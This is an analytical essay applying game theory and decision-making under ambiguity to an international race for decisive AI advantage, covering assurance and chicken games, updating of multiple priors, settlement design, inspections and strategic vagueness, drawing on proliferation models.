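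Only strong ambiguity aversion changes the choice. Under α-maxmin, a party in these games acts as if *h* were α times its lowest credible value plus (1 − α) times its highest. For the choice to change, α must be above about 0.78 in the assurance game and 0.72 in chicken.

The two games also have different policy implications. In the assurance game, a maxmin party would hold back if the loser of a race kept a little over 3 units instead of 1, which supports Mazarr's case for resilience. In chicken, fear of a mutual race restrains the party, so making that race safer can be harmful. If better safety work cut the chance of loss of control in a mutual race from 50% to 40%, a maxmin party would race.

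Ambiguity about the danger can also offset ambiguity about the rival. In the assurance game, suppose the chance of loss of control in a mutual race could be anything from zero to one-third, with one-sixth still the midpoint. The lowest expected utility of racing falls from 2.0 to 1.5, so the maxmin party holds back again. This offset occurs only if the danger comes from the two sides racing each other. If a lone racer were just as dangerous, the danger would largely cancel out of the comparison between racing and holding back, as in Tan's model.

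### What an equilibrium requires

Two maxmin parties with these beliefs would both race in the assurance game, even though each believes the other will hold back with a probability of at least 0.5. Both would be badly wrong. A theory of how both sides will behave must therefore specify which beliefs are consistent with what the rival actually does.

The standard answer is Nash equilibrium, in which each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are exactly right. The assurance game has one Nash equilibrium in which both sides hold back and another in which both race. In chicken, one side races and the other holds back. Each game also has an equilibrium in which both sides are indifferent and choose at random.

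Being exactly right is a lot to ask of rivals who have never been in such a race. Economists who brought ambiguity into game theory kept the first requirement but replaced expected utility with maxmin or a similar rule. They relaxed the second requirement in different ways.

Dow and Werlang study two-player games in *Nash equilibrium under knightian uncertainty*. In their equilibrium, each player must find credible at least one prior under which the rival is certain to choose a best response, but can also take seriously priors under which the rival makes a mistake. Dow and Werlang show that such equilibria exist for any degree of uncertainty.

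*Uncertainty, Decision, and Normal Form Games* (Klibanoff 1996) defines an equilibrium in which each player's set of priors must include what the others really do. At one extreme, each set contains a single prior, so players know exactly what their rivals do, and the result is Nash equilibrium. At the other, each set contains every possible prior, so players know nothing about what their rivals will do, and all of them follow Wald's worst-outcome rule.

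*Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo, 1995) is much stricter. A player may be unsure which best response a rival will choose, but every prior in the player's set must give zero probability to the rival's other actions. Lo wanted to change only the players' attitude to uncertainty and leave them knowing as much about each other as in Nash equilibrium.

*Ambiguous games* (Marinacci, 2000) allows players' beliefs about each other's strategies to be vague and proves that an equilibrium exists under general conditions. *Optimism and Pessimism in Games* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2006) extends this to players who sometimes welcome ambiguity. For ambiguity-averse players, both papers require a strategy to be a best response if every credible prior gives it some chance.

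These differences matter in the game of chicken. Under Nash equilibrium, two sides can't both be firmly committed to restraint, because each would race if it were sure the other was holding back. The last column of the table shows whether ambiguity changes that.

| Definition | What a player must believe about its rival | Can both sides strictly prefer restraint in chicken? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Exactly what the rival will do | No |
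| Lo | That the rival will choose a best response | No |
| Dow and Werlang | That the rival may be certain to choose a best response | Yes |
| Klibanoff | A range that includes the truth | Yes |
| Marinacci; Eichberger and Kelsey | That any strategy with some chance under every prior is a best response | Yes |

Suppose both sides find every *h* from 0.7 to 1 credible. Each evaluates its options at *h* = 0.7 and holds back. The true value, *h* = 1, is within both ranges. Each side gets 3.7, compared with an expected payoff of about 2.85 in the equilibrium where both choose at random. Lo's definition excludes mutual restraint because holding back is each side's only best response, so the other side would have to be certain of it and would then race.

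Lo's requirement seems too strong for AI rivals. He shows that players satisfy it if they know each other's beliefs, payoffs and rationality, but Drexler's list suggests that the leading powers know far less.

But Lo objects that under the looser definitions, Dow and Werlang's and Klibanoff's, complete ignorance about the rival counts as an equilibrium in every game, even when players know nothing about their opponents' beliefs or rationality. These definitions therefore allow mutual restraint in chicken, but an analyst can't use them to predict it without already knowing how uncertain the two sides are.

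The definitions also differ on whether players can toss a coin to choose a strategy. Klibanoff and Lo allow this, but Dow and Werlang don't. For an ambiguity-averse player, a coin toss can hedge against uncertainty about the rival's move. Klibanoff proves that in a two-by-two game it never helps if the same move by the rival is worst for both of a player's options. In both games here, the worst case is always that the rival races, so neither side would gain from tossing a coin.

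### Complements and substitutes

Eichberger and Kelsey offer a way to vary the amount of ambiguity directly. In their simplest model, a player has a definite belief about what its rival will do but isn't fully confident in it. If *t* is the weight the player gives to its doubts, a completely pessimistic player values an option at

(1 − *t*) × (its expected utility if the belief is right) + *t* × (its worst payoff).

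A player who believes its rival will hold back therefore chooses as if *h* were 1 − *t*. In the assurance game, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium only if *t* is below about 0.41. In chicken, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once *t* exceeds about 0.23. The next table omits equilibria in which a side is indifferent.

| Weight on doubt | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both hold back, or both race | One races, one holds back |
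| 0.3 | Both hold back, or both race | Both hold back |
| 0.5 | Both race | Both hold back |

Ambiguity aversion affects the two games differently because restraint is a *strategic complement* in the assurance game and a *strategic substitute* in chicken. In the assurance game, a rival's restraint makes restraint more attractive, since holding back yields 1 less than racing if the rival races and 0.7 more if it doesn't. In chicken, it makes restraint less attractive, since holding back yields 1 more than racing if the rival races and 0.3 less if it doesn't.

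Eichberger and Kelsey prove general results about games in which each player benefits when the others increase their actions. If the actions are complements, more ambiguity aversion lowers the players' actions or leaves them unchanged in both the highest and the lowest equilibrium. If the actions are substitutes, it raises them. Optimism about ambiguity has the opposite effects, so two optimistic rivals would be more likely to hold back in an assurance game and to race in chicken.

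The results also apply when players can choose how much restraint to show. But the result for substitutes covers only symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. It may not hold in a race with a clear leader, who would have much better chances than the laggard if both raced.

Chicken resembles the problem of paying for a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed. Each side wants the other to provide the restraint that keeps both safe. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity* (Eichberger and Kelsey, 2002), greater uncertainty increases voluntary donations to a public good, because people are less willing to count on others to pay.

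In an assurance game, how much doubt restraint can survive depends on the stakes. The limit of 0.41 is the possible gain from restraint, 0.7, divided by 1.7, the sum of the possible gain and the possible loss. Klibanoff discusses a harsher game in which trusting the other player gains 1 if the trust is justified and loses 7 if it isn't. In that game, restraint fails once the doubt exceeds one-eighth. Klibanoff writes that he would be tempted to predict that players who had never met or played before would both play safe rather than trust each other.

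Verification could keep doubt below such limits. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. They say verification has succeeded under these conditions. The argument is much weaker if companies reach superintelligence by improving the models they already sell, because inspectors would then have to distinguish a forbidden project from an ordinary product.

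### When racing is dominant

Ambiguity aversion makes no difference to a player with a dominant strategy, meaning one that is better whatever the rival does. If racing alone is worth 4 instead of 3 and nothing else changes, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better by 0.3 if the rival holds back and by 1 if the rival races.

Maxmin can't reverse this. At the credible *h* where racing does worst, holding back is worth even less, so racing has the higher worst-case value however wide the range is. Roussel and colleagues count the prisoner's dilemma as part of Preemption, the situation in which both states race. In their model, Preemption occurs when the two states are almost equally capable.

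A dominant strategy settles the choice of the player who has it, but the rival may still doubt that the player will use it. In one of Klibanoff's examples, one player has a dominant strategy. The second player gets 2 by relying on the first to use it and 0 by playing safe. If the first player makes a mistake, the second loses 100 by relying on the first and gets 4 by playing safe. The second player will play safe if it finds it credible that the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 53.

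Dow and Werlang have a similar example. A government might likewise prepare for its rival to start a race, even if starting one would be irrational, because the rival's leaders could misjudge their interests. Klibanoff offers a stricter version of his equilibrium that excludes such beliefs by assuming that all players know each other to be rational.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times doesn't normally lead to cooperation. Both players will defect in the last round, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning works back to the first round. Dow and Werlang use ambiguity to break this reasoning, known as backward induction. Their result is some reason for hope about Forethought's staged agreements, which might otherwise unravel as the final date approaches.

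### Doubt about the technology

Ambiguity can also make cooperation possible when it concerns the world rather than the rival. Lo shows this with a modified prisoner's dilemma. In a version adapted to the AI race, mutual restraint is worth 3.7 to each side, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. An unknown fact about the technology favours one side. Racing alone is worth 4 to that side and 3.5 to the other.

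Let *x* be the probability that the technology favours side A. Racing alone is worth 3.5 + 0.5*x* to A and 4 − 0.5*x* to B. These values always add up to 7.5, so at least one is 3.75 or more. If the sides agree on a single value of *x*, at least one therefore prefers to race whatever its rival does. The other side then races too, and each gets 1.

If both sides find every *x* from 0.2 to 0.8 credible, each values racing alone at only 3.6. Each then prefers to hold back if the other does, so mutual restraint, which gives each side 3.7, becomes an equilibrium. A mutual race remains an equilibrium.

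This equilibrium satisfies even Lo's strict definition, because neither side has to doubt what the other will do. Each side judges breaking away by what it would get if the technology favoured its rival. The equilibrium therefore requires that breaking away sometimes be worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth more than 3.7 even to the unfavoured side, racing would again be dominant, and ambiguity about the technology would make no difference.

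### Evidence from experiments

It would be hard to tell from a real race whether the rivals were ambiguity averse. In the assurance game and in chicken, a maxmin party acts exactly like an expected-utility maximizer who puts *h* at the bottom of the range. Lo proves something similar for all two-player games under his definition. An observer who saw only the players' actions could always explain them with ordinary probabilities.

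Experimenters can find out more, because they can also study what players believe. Klibanoff reports that in four such experiments, run by Camerer and Karjalainen in 1994, between 40% and 65% of subjects showed some ambiguity aversion, though it was often modest. This suggests that people can be ambiguity averse about opponents as well as about draws from urns. But modest aversion would not have changed the choice in either of the games above.

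Experiments with public goods come closer to testing Eichberger and Kelsey's predictions. Subjects tend to give less than Nash equilibrium predicts when the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, which makes contributions complements. They tend to give more than it predicts when only the largest contribution counts, which makes contributions substitutes. Ambiguity aversion would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary pessimism about what other people will give.

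Klibanoff suggests an experiment that could help separate the two. Researchers would first measure subjects' utilities using known odds, and their ambiguity aversion using bets like Ellsberg's. The subjects would then play simple games while researchers varied how much the subjects knew about their opponents, for instance by showing them a record of past games or letting opponents talk to each other beforehand. If the theory is right, evidence that an opponent usually holds back should make ambiguity-averse subjects more cooperative in an assurance game and more aggressive in chicken.

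## Would an ambiguity-averse party keep to a settlement as it learns more?

The commitment problem is that any rational party may want to leave a settlement once its incentives change, for example because it has pulled far ahead. An ambiguity-averse party may have another reason to leave, because evidence about its rival can reverse its ranking of two plans that a party with a single prior would rank the same way before and after seeing the evidence.

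### How news reverses a choice

Suppose there are three possible outcomes: side A wins, side B wins, or neither does. Winning means gaining a decisive advantage. The chance that neither side wins is known to be 1/3, but nobody knows how the remaining 2/3 divides between A and B. A has to choose between two plans, each of which brings it a payment with a utility of 1 in some outcomes and nothing in the others.

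| Plan | Neither wins | A wins | B wins | Worst-case value beforehand | Worst-case value once B is out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: payment if either side wins | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Plan 2: payment unless A wins | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Beforehand, a maxmin party prefers plan 1, because its chance of receiving the payment is exactly 2/3 however the unknown part divides, while under plan 2 the chance could be as low as 1/3. Then A learns that B's programme has failed, so B can't win. Plan 1 now pays only if A wins, which may be impossible. Plan 2 pays only if neither side wins, which has a chance of at least 1/3, so A switches to preferring plan 2.

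Both plans give the same payoff if B wins, so by the sure-thing principle the news doesn't change which plan a party with a single prior prefers. For the maxmin party, the payoff if B wins was a hedge against the payoff if A wins, and the news removes one of those two payoffs.

The three outcomes correspond to the colours in Ellsberg's second urn. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) and *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) both use that urn to study changes of plan.

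A much less cautious party would also reverse its choice. Suppose the chance that A wins, given that somebody does, lies between 0.2 and 0.8, as in the running example. Plan 1 then scores 0.67 against plan 2's 0.47 before the news, and 0.29 against 0.38 after it. The same reversal happens with any range centred on one half, and under α-maxmin with any α above 0.5. But if the range is only 0.45 to 0.55, plan 2 ends up ahead by less than 0.003, so even a very slight disadvantage to switching would keep A on plan 1.

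### What to do with each prior

These figures come from *prior-by-prior updating*, in which the party applies Bayes' rule to every prior in its set. The table shows the results for three of A's priors.

| Chance that A wins, before the news | Chance of hearing that B is out | Chance that A wins, after the news |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

The news was unlikely under the prior in the top row, but A still takes that prior as seriously as the others. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1991) proposed *maximum-likelihood updating* for sets of priors, which keeps only the priors under which the news was most likely. Here only the prior in the bottom row remains, so A's chance of winning becomes exactly 2/3, and A stays with plan 1.

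This rule reverses a different choice. Suppose A chooses between a payment only if it wins and a payment only if neither side wins. Before the news, the second is better, by 1/3 to 0. After the news, the first is better, by 2/3 to 1/3. Hanany and Klibanoff report that each of the established updating rules reverses this choice, the earlier one, or both.

### When news widens the range

Learning the answer to a question can also leave a party less certain about some event, by widening its range of probabilities for that event whatever the answer is. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) call this dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

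In the earlier example of a doubtful settlement, A's utility is 3.7 if B keeps the settlement and 0 if not. Suppose A knows that the chance of B keeping it is exactly one half, so the settlement is worth 1.85. The worst-case values of racing and preventive action are still 0.80 and 0.90. A spy now reports to A on whether B intends to keep the settlement, but the spy may be a double agent who always reports the opposite of the truth. A thinks the chance that the spy is honest could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, and that this chance does not depend on B's intentions.

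If the spy says that B is loyal, the chance that B is loyal equals the chance that the spy is honest, which is between 0.2 and 0.8. If the spy says that B will cheat, the chance that B is loyal equals the chance that the spy is lying, which is also between 0.2 and 0.8. Either way, the settlement's worst-case value falls to 0.74. A party that was content with the settlement now ranks it last and preventive action first, even if the spy said that B is loyal.

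Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, note that this conflicts with the familiar result that, with a single prior, free information is worth having before a final decision. A reassuring report can make the settlement look worse only if A suspects that the spy is wrong more often than right, so A could prevent this by establishing that the spy is right at least half the time.

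A longer record might eventually narrow the range. In models of repeated draws from one urn, ambiguity disappears as the draws accumulate, though *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* presents a model where it can persist. A race for a decisive advantage happens once, so rivals can't count on this kind of evidence.

### Ways to keep the plan, and what they cost

According to *Dynamic decision making under ambiguity* (2021), anyone who isn't neutral towards ambiguity has to relax either dynamic consistency, the principle of carrying out the plan one made, or consequentialism, the principle of ignoring outcomes that can no longer happen.

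#### Rectangular priors

Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that a maxmin party can keep both principles, for news of a kind it expects, if its set of priors is *rectangular*. This means that if the probability of each piece of news comes from one prior in the set, and the probabilities given that news come from another, the combined prior is also in the set.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that A's set fails this test. The prior most favourable to B gives a 1/3 chance of hearing that B is out. The prior most favourable to A gives a 1/3 chance that neither side wins after that news. Combining these two chances gives a 1/9 chance that neither side wins, but A knows that the chance is 1/3.

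*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2021) treats priors as the opinions of experts and adds new experts until the set is rectangular. Here, some of the new experts would have to put the chance of no winner at 1/9 and others at 1. A would then value plan 1 at 0 and plan 2 at 1/3 from the start. It would never change its mind, but only because it had discarded the one probability it knew, the chance of no winner.

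A similar restriction applies to the smooth ambiguity rule, according to *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko, 2022).

#### Consistent planning

A party can instead accept that it will change its mind, predict when, and choose only among plans it expects to carry out. Economists call this consistent planning and usually describe it as a game between a person's present and future selves. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, derives it from assumptions about how a single person ranks whole decision trees.

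A consistent planner knows that it would switch to plan 2 if it learned that B was ruled out. So if it can still switch, signing plan 1 is worth only 1/3 to it, the same as plan 2. If it could avoid the news, plan 1 would be worth 2/3. With linear utility, it would therefore give up as much as a third of the payment to avoid the news, or a fifth with the running example's range.

A party that doesn't foresee its own change of mind can do even worse. Suppose it pays a small fee to sign plan 1 instead of plan 2, then switches to plan 2 after the news. It gets what plan 2 would have given it anyway, minus the fee, whoever wins.

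#### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism by having a party update only the priors that support the plan it chose. After choosing plan 1, A keeps the priors on which its own victory is at least as likely as no victory. Once B is out, A's chance of winning under these priors is between 1/2 and 2/3, so A stays with plan 1.

If A had instead chosen a payment only if neither side wins, it would keep the opposite priors, and the same news would put its chance between 0 and 1/2. A's beliefs about the race would then depend on which treaty it had signed. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a party has no reason to drop different priors in the two cases, since the facts are the same. They add that the rule gives a party little guidance beyond making a plan and sticking to it.

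Hanany and Klibanoff had already argued that consistency prevents dominated choices and ensures that information never has a negative value. Like some earlier theorists, they hold that later choices may legitimately depend on earlier ones. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff 2009) extends the approach to other rules, including regret-based ones. Minimax regret also needs this approach, because otherwise the news can change which plan A prefers. With A's full set of priors, the highest average regret before the news is 1/3 for plan 1 and 2/3 for plan 2, so A prefers plan 1. After the news, it rises to 1 for plan 1 and stays at 2/3 for plan 2, so A prefers plan 2.

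The protection covers only the plan the party chose. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule in the family they study can always preserve the ranking of the other plans. If A's treaty collapsed and A had to choose between two alternatives, news could still have reversed how A ranked them.

### Is the party irrational?

*The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, concludes from these drawbacks that Ellsberg's choices were never rational. It borrows its test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, which counts a choice as rational if people don't regret it after someone has explained what it implies.

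One of their examples concerns sunk costs. Suppose the payment is 10 units and A can buy insurance that pays 10 units if B wins. A must also decide whether to back its own victory or no victory by either side if B drops out. If the insurance costs 3 units, A's best plan is to buy it and back its own victory, which has a worst-case value of 3.67 units. If the insurance costs more than 3.33 units, A does better to skip it and back no victory, which has a worst-case value of 3.33 units.

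Once B is out, the insurance can no longer pay out and the premium can't be recovered, so A faces the same decision whether or not it bought the policy. Yet if A follows its plan, it backs itself in one case and not in the other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this inconsistency would embarrass anyone who understood it, since ignoring sunk costs is among the first lessons of economics.

They suggest that people in experiments misapply a sensible habit of wariness. Outside the laboratory, whoever offers a bet often knows more about the odds or can change them, but an experimenter's urn poses no such danger. They cite an experiment by the economist Yoram Halevy, in which 95% of subjects who failed to combine known probabilities correctly were ambiguity averse, while 96% of those who succeeded were indifferent to ambiguity.

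In an AI race, the opponent really does know things A doesn't and can change the odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call caution in such cases perfectly rational, though they would model it with game theory rather than treat it as a matter of taste. Their criticism is therefore weaker against a government that fears what its rival may be hiding than against one that is equally cautious about technical questions neither side can answer or influence.

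*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) defends ambiguity aversion by criticizing the alternative, Savage's axioms. These require a person's choices to be consistent with each other but not with any evidence, so someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them. The paper argues that it is also irrational to act as if one had good reasons for a belief when one has none.

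Gilboa and colleagues give an example close to the choice of preventive action. An American administration must decide whether to go to war with a country that may be building nuclear weapons, and its experts disagree about whether it is. If a 90% probability would justify war and a 20% probability wouldn't, Gilboa and colleagues think it would be irrational for the administration to pick 90% and act on it. It could instead keep the peace unless it had good reasons for war, or use a worst-case analysis. They admit that both approaches have flaws, but say that following Savage's axioms does too, and that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

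They also think that Savage's axioms are more compelling in some problems than in others. In Ellsberg's single-urn problem, the colours are natural states, and people can check afterwards which colour was drawn. When a president chooses between war and peace, each state has to specify what would happen under both, and nobody will observe the result of the option not taken. By this standard, the axioms are more compelling for plans 1 and 2, where everyone would eventually see who won, than for the choice between racing and settling.

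Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that existing theories haven't shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational, but argues that a rational person can aim for robust choices. He argues that these choices properly depend on context and may violate the usual consistency conditions. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the standard method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

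The critics argue persuasively that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks once a party has to make more than one decision, but less persuasively that a government should avoid them by inventing a probability. Before signing a settlement, the government should still work out which news would make it want to change the terms.

### Terms that survive the news

The papers discussed here are mostly about bets and urns, so what follows for an AI settlement is an inference from the theory.

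A firm settlement with a fixed share is safer than plan 1 or plan 2, at least if the party updates prior by prior. If some news makes the party prefer racing to its guaranteed share, then every prior in its set must rate racing above that share once the news arrives. So under every prior, "settle, but race if this news arrives" was better than "settle" from the beginning, and the party would already have wanted that exception. It leaves because the news has changed its incentives, as any rational party might, and not because ambiguity has reversed its ranking.

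Maximum-likelihood updating removes this protection. Suppose A is guaranteed half of the prize if it settles, while racing gives it the whole prize if it wins and nothing if it loses. When B drops out, a party that updates prior by prior still thinks it may have no chance of winning, so it keeps the settlement. A party using maximum likelihood puts its chance at exactly 2/3 and races. Yet before the news, the same party valued the plan "settle, but race if B drops out" at only 1/3 of the prize, less than the guaranteed half. A government that takes good news as proof it was always the favourite is therefore an unreliable partner even under a fixed-share deal.

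When payments depend on who wins, the timing of disclosures matters. News that only one side is out of the race causes the reversal in the example because it resolves just part of the ambiguity. Learning whether *anyone* will win does not cause a reversal, nor does learning the full result. An inspection body could therefore publish its findings on both sides' programmes together. But a cheat would gain time while the inspectors finished their work on the other side, so evidence of a breach should probably be published without waiting. Joint publication also wouldn't control when each side learns something by spying.

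Inspectors also need a known record of accuracy before they report on anything important. To a maxmin party, a report from a source of doubtful honesty can be worse than no report, as the double agent example shows.

An open-ended review clause lets a party act on a reversal. A party that foresaw this would resist the clause or ask for something in return, while a party that didn't might sign and later demand different terms. Forethought's staged agreements carry the same risk because they require new negotiations. The parties could reduce this risk by writing down in advance what follows from each possible finding and which fallback applies if the main terms fail.

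Such terms help only if they are binding. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that people may bind themselves to influence an opponent or to resist a craving, such as the urge to smoke. They object to binding oneself against one's own future reasoning, because a person who dislikes where that reasoning leads can change it. Parties to a treaty can bind themselves for a different reason, to reassure each other. If one party wants to renegotiate, its rival can't tell whether it has changed its mind or secretly pulled ahead.

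## Does deliberate vagueness restrain a rival or provoke it?

Some of what a party doesn't know about its rival is missing because the rival prefers it that way. Strategic ambiguity is deliberate vagueness about one's own capabilities or intentions. Governments practise it in the hope that doubt will make others careful, but a careful rival may decide to strike before things get worse. They can be vague about three things:

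- Capability. Israel doesn't disclose whether it has nuclear weapons.
- Intentions. A state close to a decisive advantage may not say what it would do with one.
- Red lines. The United States keeps China and Taiwan guessing about whether it would fight in a war over the island. RAND's *'Strategic Ambiguity' May Have U.S. and Taiwan Trapped in a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) calls the intended effect "dual deterrence", because the doubt is meant to restrain both of them.

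### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to remove all doubt, because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) ask when such deliberate ambiguity makes the world safer.

In their model, a small power secretly decides whether to pay for a weapons programme, which may fail. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack. Doves in the big power never want to attack and hawks always do, while opportunists attack only if they think the small power is probably unarmed. There is also a small chance that the small power's leader is dangerous and might, for example, share weapons with terrorists.

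The small power always tries to arm if everyone can see whether it has weapons, because opportunists would attack it if it were unarmed. If nobody can see, opportunists may be deterred by the chance that it is armed, so it has less reason to pay for weapons.

The size of this effect depends on the figures. Suppose the big power's gain from attacking an unarmed state is equally likely to be anything from −5 to 5, and it loses an extra 10 if the state is armed. It loses 4 if it leaves weapons with an ordinary leader and 12 if it leaves them with a dangerous one. One leader in ten is dangerous, and half of all weapons programmes succeed. The small power loses 1.25 times as much from an attack as weapons would save it. Arming is costly if the programme costs 40% of what it would save on average in an attack, and cheap if it costs 20%. These figures satisfy the model's assumptions and give the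 following results.

| | Full disclosure | Ambiguity, arming costly | Ambiguity, arming cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small power is armed | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| Chance of an attack | 25% | 40% | 24% |
| Chance of an attack on an armed state | 0% | 9% | 12% |

When arming is costly, ambiguity halves the chance that the small power has weapons but makes an attack more likely. Every type of big power still prefers ambiguity to disclosure, and the small power slightly prefers it too, because it saves money on weapons. When arming is cheap, the small power arms as often under ambiguity as under disclosure, and half of the attacks hit an armed state. Opportunists would avoid those mistakes if they had inspections. If arming is so expensive that the small power wouldn't do it even under disclosure, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity.

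A small power that reveals its weapons can deter opportunists, but it may also provoke an attack. Weapons are worth more to dangerous leaders, so the big power may infer from the disclosure that it faces one. Demands for inspections also reveal something about the big power, since in one equilibrium only opportunists make them. Doves and hawks both send a conciliatory message, because they have already decided whether to attack and just want the small power to stay unarmed. That message works only if the small power doesn't think the sender is too likely to be a hawk.

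Despite the title, this is a model of risk. Every player calculates with known probabilities, and none is averse to ambiguity.

### When the stronger side can pay

*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) is much less favourable to doubt. In its model, the big power can attack, do nothing, or offer a payment for verified disarmament. It doesn't know whether the small power is "motivated", meaning it wants weapons for their own sake, or a normal state that would use them only if attacked.

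Suppose the two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The big power would lose 1 if a motivated state kept its weapons, and it thinks there is a 30% chance that it faces one, so its average loss from tolerating the weapons is 0.3. It would lose 0.25 by paying enough to disarm a motivated state and 0.2 by attacking an armed state, so it attacks. A normal state that expects to be attacked also arms itself, although weapons are no use to it in peacetime, and war is certain.

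Inspections would let the big power see that a normal state was unarmed. They would also make the big power more willing to pay, since it wouldn't waste money on a state with nothing to give up. Benson and Wen find that inspections usually make peace and non-proliferation more likely, and that doubt about whether a state is armed is best for both sides only under limited conditions. They point out that 190 countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and only four have not. These numbers are weak evidence about whether doubt deters, because many signatories never wanted nuclear weapons.

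The two papers disagree largely because they assume different consequences for a state that proves it is weak. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, an opportunist gains by attacking an unarmed state and can't credibly promise not to. In Benson and Wen's, the big power loses by attacking an unarmed state, so a weak state can safely reveal its weakness. AI rivals could fit either model. A government that only fears being overtaken has no reason to sabotage a rival it knows to be far behind, but one that wants dominance might do so.

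In both models, ambiguity deters rivals only if they have good reason to suspect that the state is armed. If ambiguity protected the state completely, the state would have no need to arm, its rivals would realise this, and the protection would disappear. So a state can't deter rivals by being vague about whether it has an AI project if they know it has no reason to run one.

### Two worst cases

A maxmin party reacts to vagueness by looking at the worst odds it finds credible. Let *q* be the chance that the rival is armed. In Baliga and Sjöström's set-up, the big power's options are worth:

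attacking: gain from attacking − *q* × extra cost of fighting an armed rival

waiting: −*q* × harm from leaving the rival armed.

The value of attacking and the value of not attacking both fall as *q*, the probability that the rival is armed, rises, so a maxmin big power judges both at the highest credible *q*. Vagueness about weapons deters an attack if the big power would lose more by fighting an armed rival than by leaving it armed, and provokes one if the big power would lose more by leaving it armed.

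In the figures above, the extra cost of fighting is 10 and the average harm from waiting is 4.8. If an opportunist would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and knows that *q* is 10%, it attacks. If it instead finds every *q* up to 50% credible, its worst case is −4 from attacking and −2.4 from waiting, so it holds back.

Suppose the small power is also vague about its intentions, and the big power can't rule out a 90% chance that its leader is dangerous. The harm from leaving the small power armed rises to 11.2 and waiting scores −5.6, so the opportunist attacks. So does a mild dove that would lose 0.5 by attacking an unarmed state. Doubt about weapons therefore restrains a rival if it thinks it can tolerate them, and provokes it otherwise.

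In an AI race, a rival can be vague about several facts at once, and each affects a different option. The next table uses the doubtful settlement again, except that the lowest credible chance that the rival keeps its promise starts at 0.3 instead of 0.2. Each row adds another kind of vagueness to those above it.

| What the rival also leaves vague | Prevention | Racing | Settlement | Maxmin choice |
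|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.11 | Settlement |
| Its intentions (lowest chance of a kept promise falls to 0.2) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Prevention |
| Where its data centres are (prevention's lowest chance of success falls to 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Racing |
| How advanced its models are (the party's lowest chance of winning falls to 0.15) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.74 | Prevention |

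Vagueness restrains a maxmin rival if it lowers the worst-case value of attacking below that of the best peaceful option. It provokes an attack if it lowers the worst-case value of every peaceful option below that of attacking. A government that hides everything about its AI programme lowers the values of both attacking and peace, so the rival's choice may depend on differences as small as the 0.01 in the last row.

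### Would the winner show restraint?

A state that expects to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to be clear about its intentions, since its rivals may otherwise attack first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could credibly promise not to abuse such an advantage over its adversaries. Adversaries would be hardest to convince if they were already very confident that the United States would win and abuse its position. The paper considers it more realistic that they would stay uncertain, in which case restraint mechanisms might keep them from becoming fearful enough to start a preventive war.

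Uncertainty helps less if the adversary is ambiguity averse. Suppose a restrained winner would leave the loser with 100 units, a utility of 2, and an unrestrained winner would leave it with 1 unit, a utility of 0. The adversary considers any probability of restraint from 0.2 to 0.9 credible. At the midpoints of the credible ranges, waiting is worth 1.1 and preventive action 0.95, so an expected-utility maximizer waits. An adversary that follows the maxmin rule compares the worst cases, where waiting is worth 0.4 and preventive action 0.9, so it acts.

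To stop a maxmin adversary from attacking, the leader has to raise the lowest credible chance of restraint above 0.45. As with inspections, reassurance that doesn't raise this minimum makes no difference.

### Choosing to be unpredictable

Vagueness about red lines can be useful when a threat has two audiences. If the United States promised to defend Taiwan, Taiwan might spend less on its own defence, which economists call moral hazard. If it promised to stay neutral, China might attack. Stanca and Porcellacchia (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, conclude that the strongest deterrent is a pledge that is ambiguous "in the Ellsberg sense". Such a pledge deters China as much as certain American intervention would, while Taiwan still prepares as if the United States won't fight.

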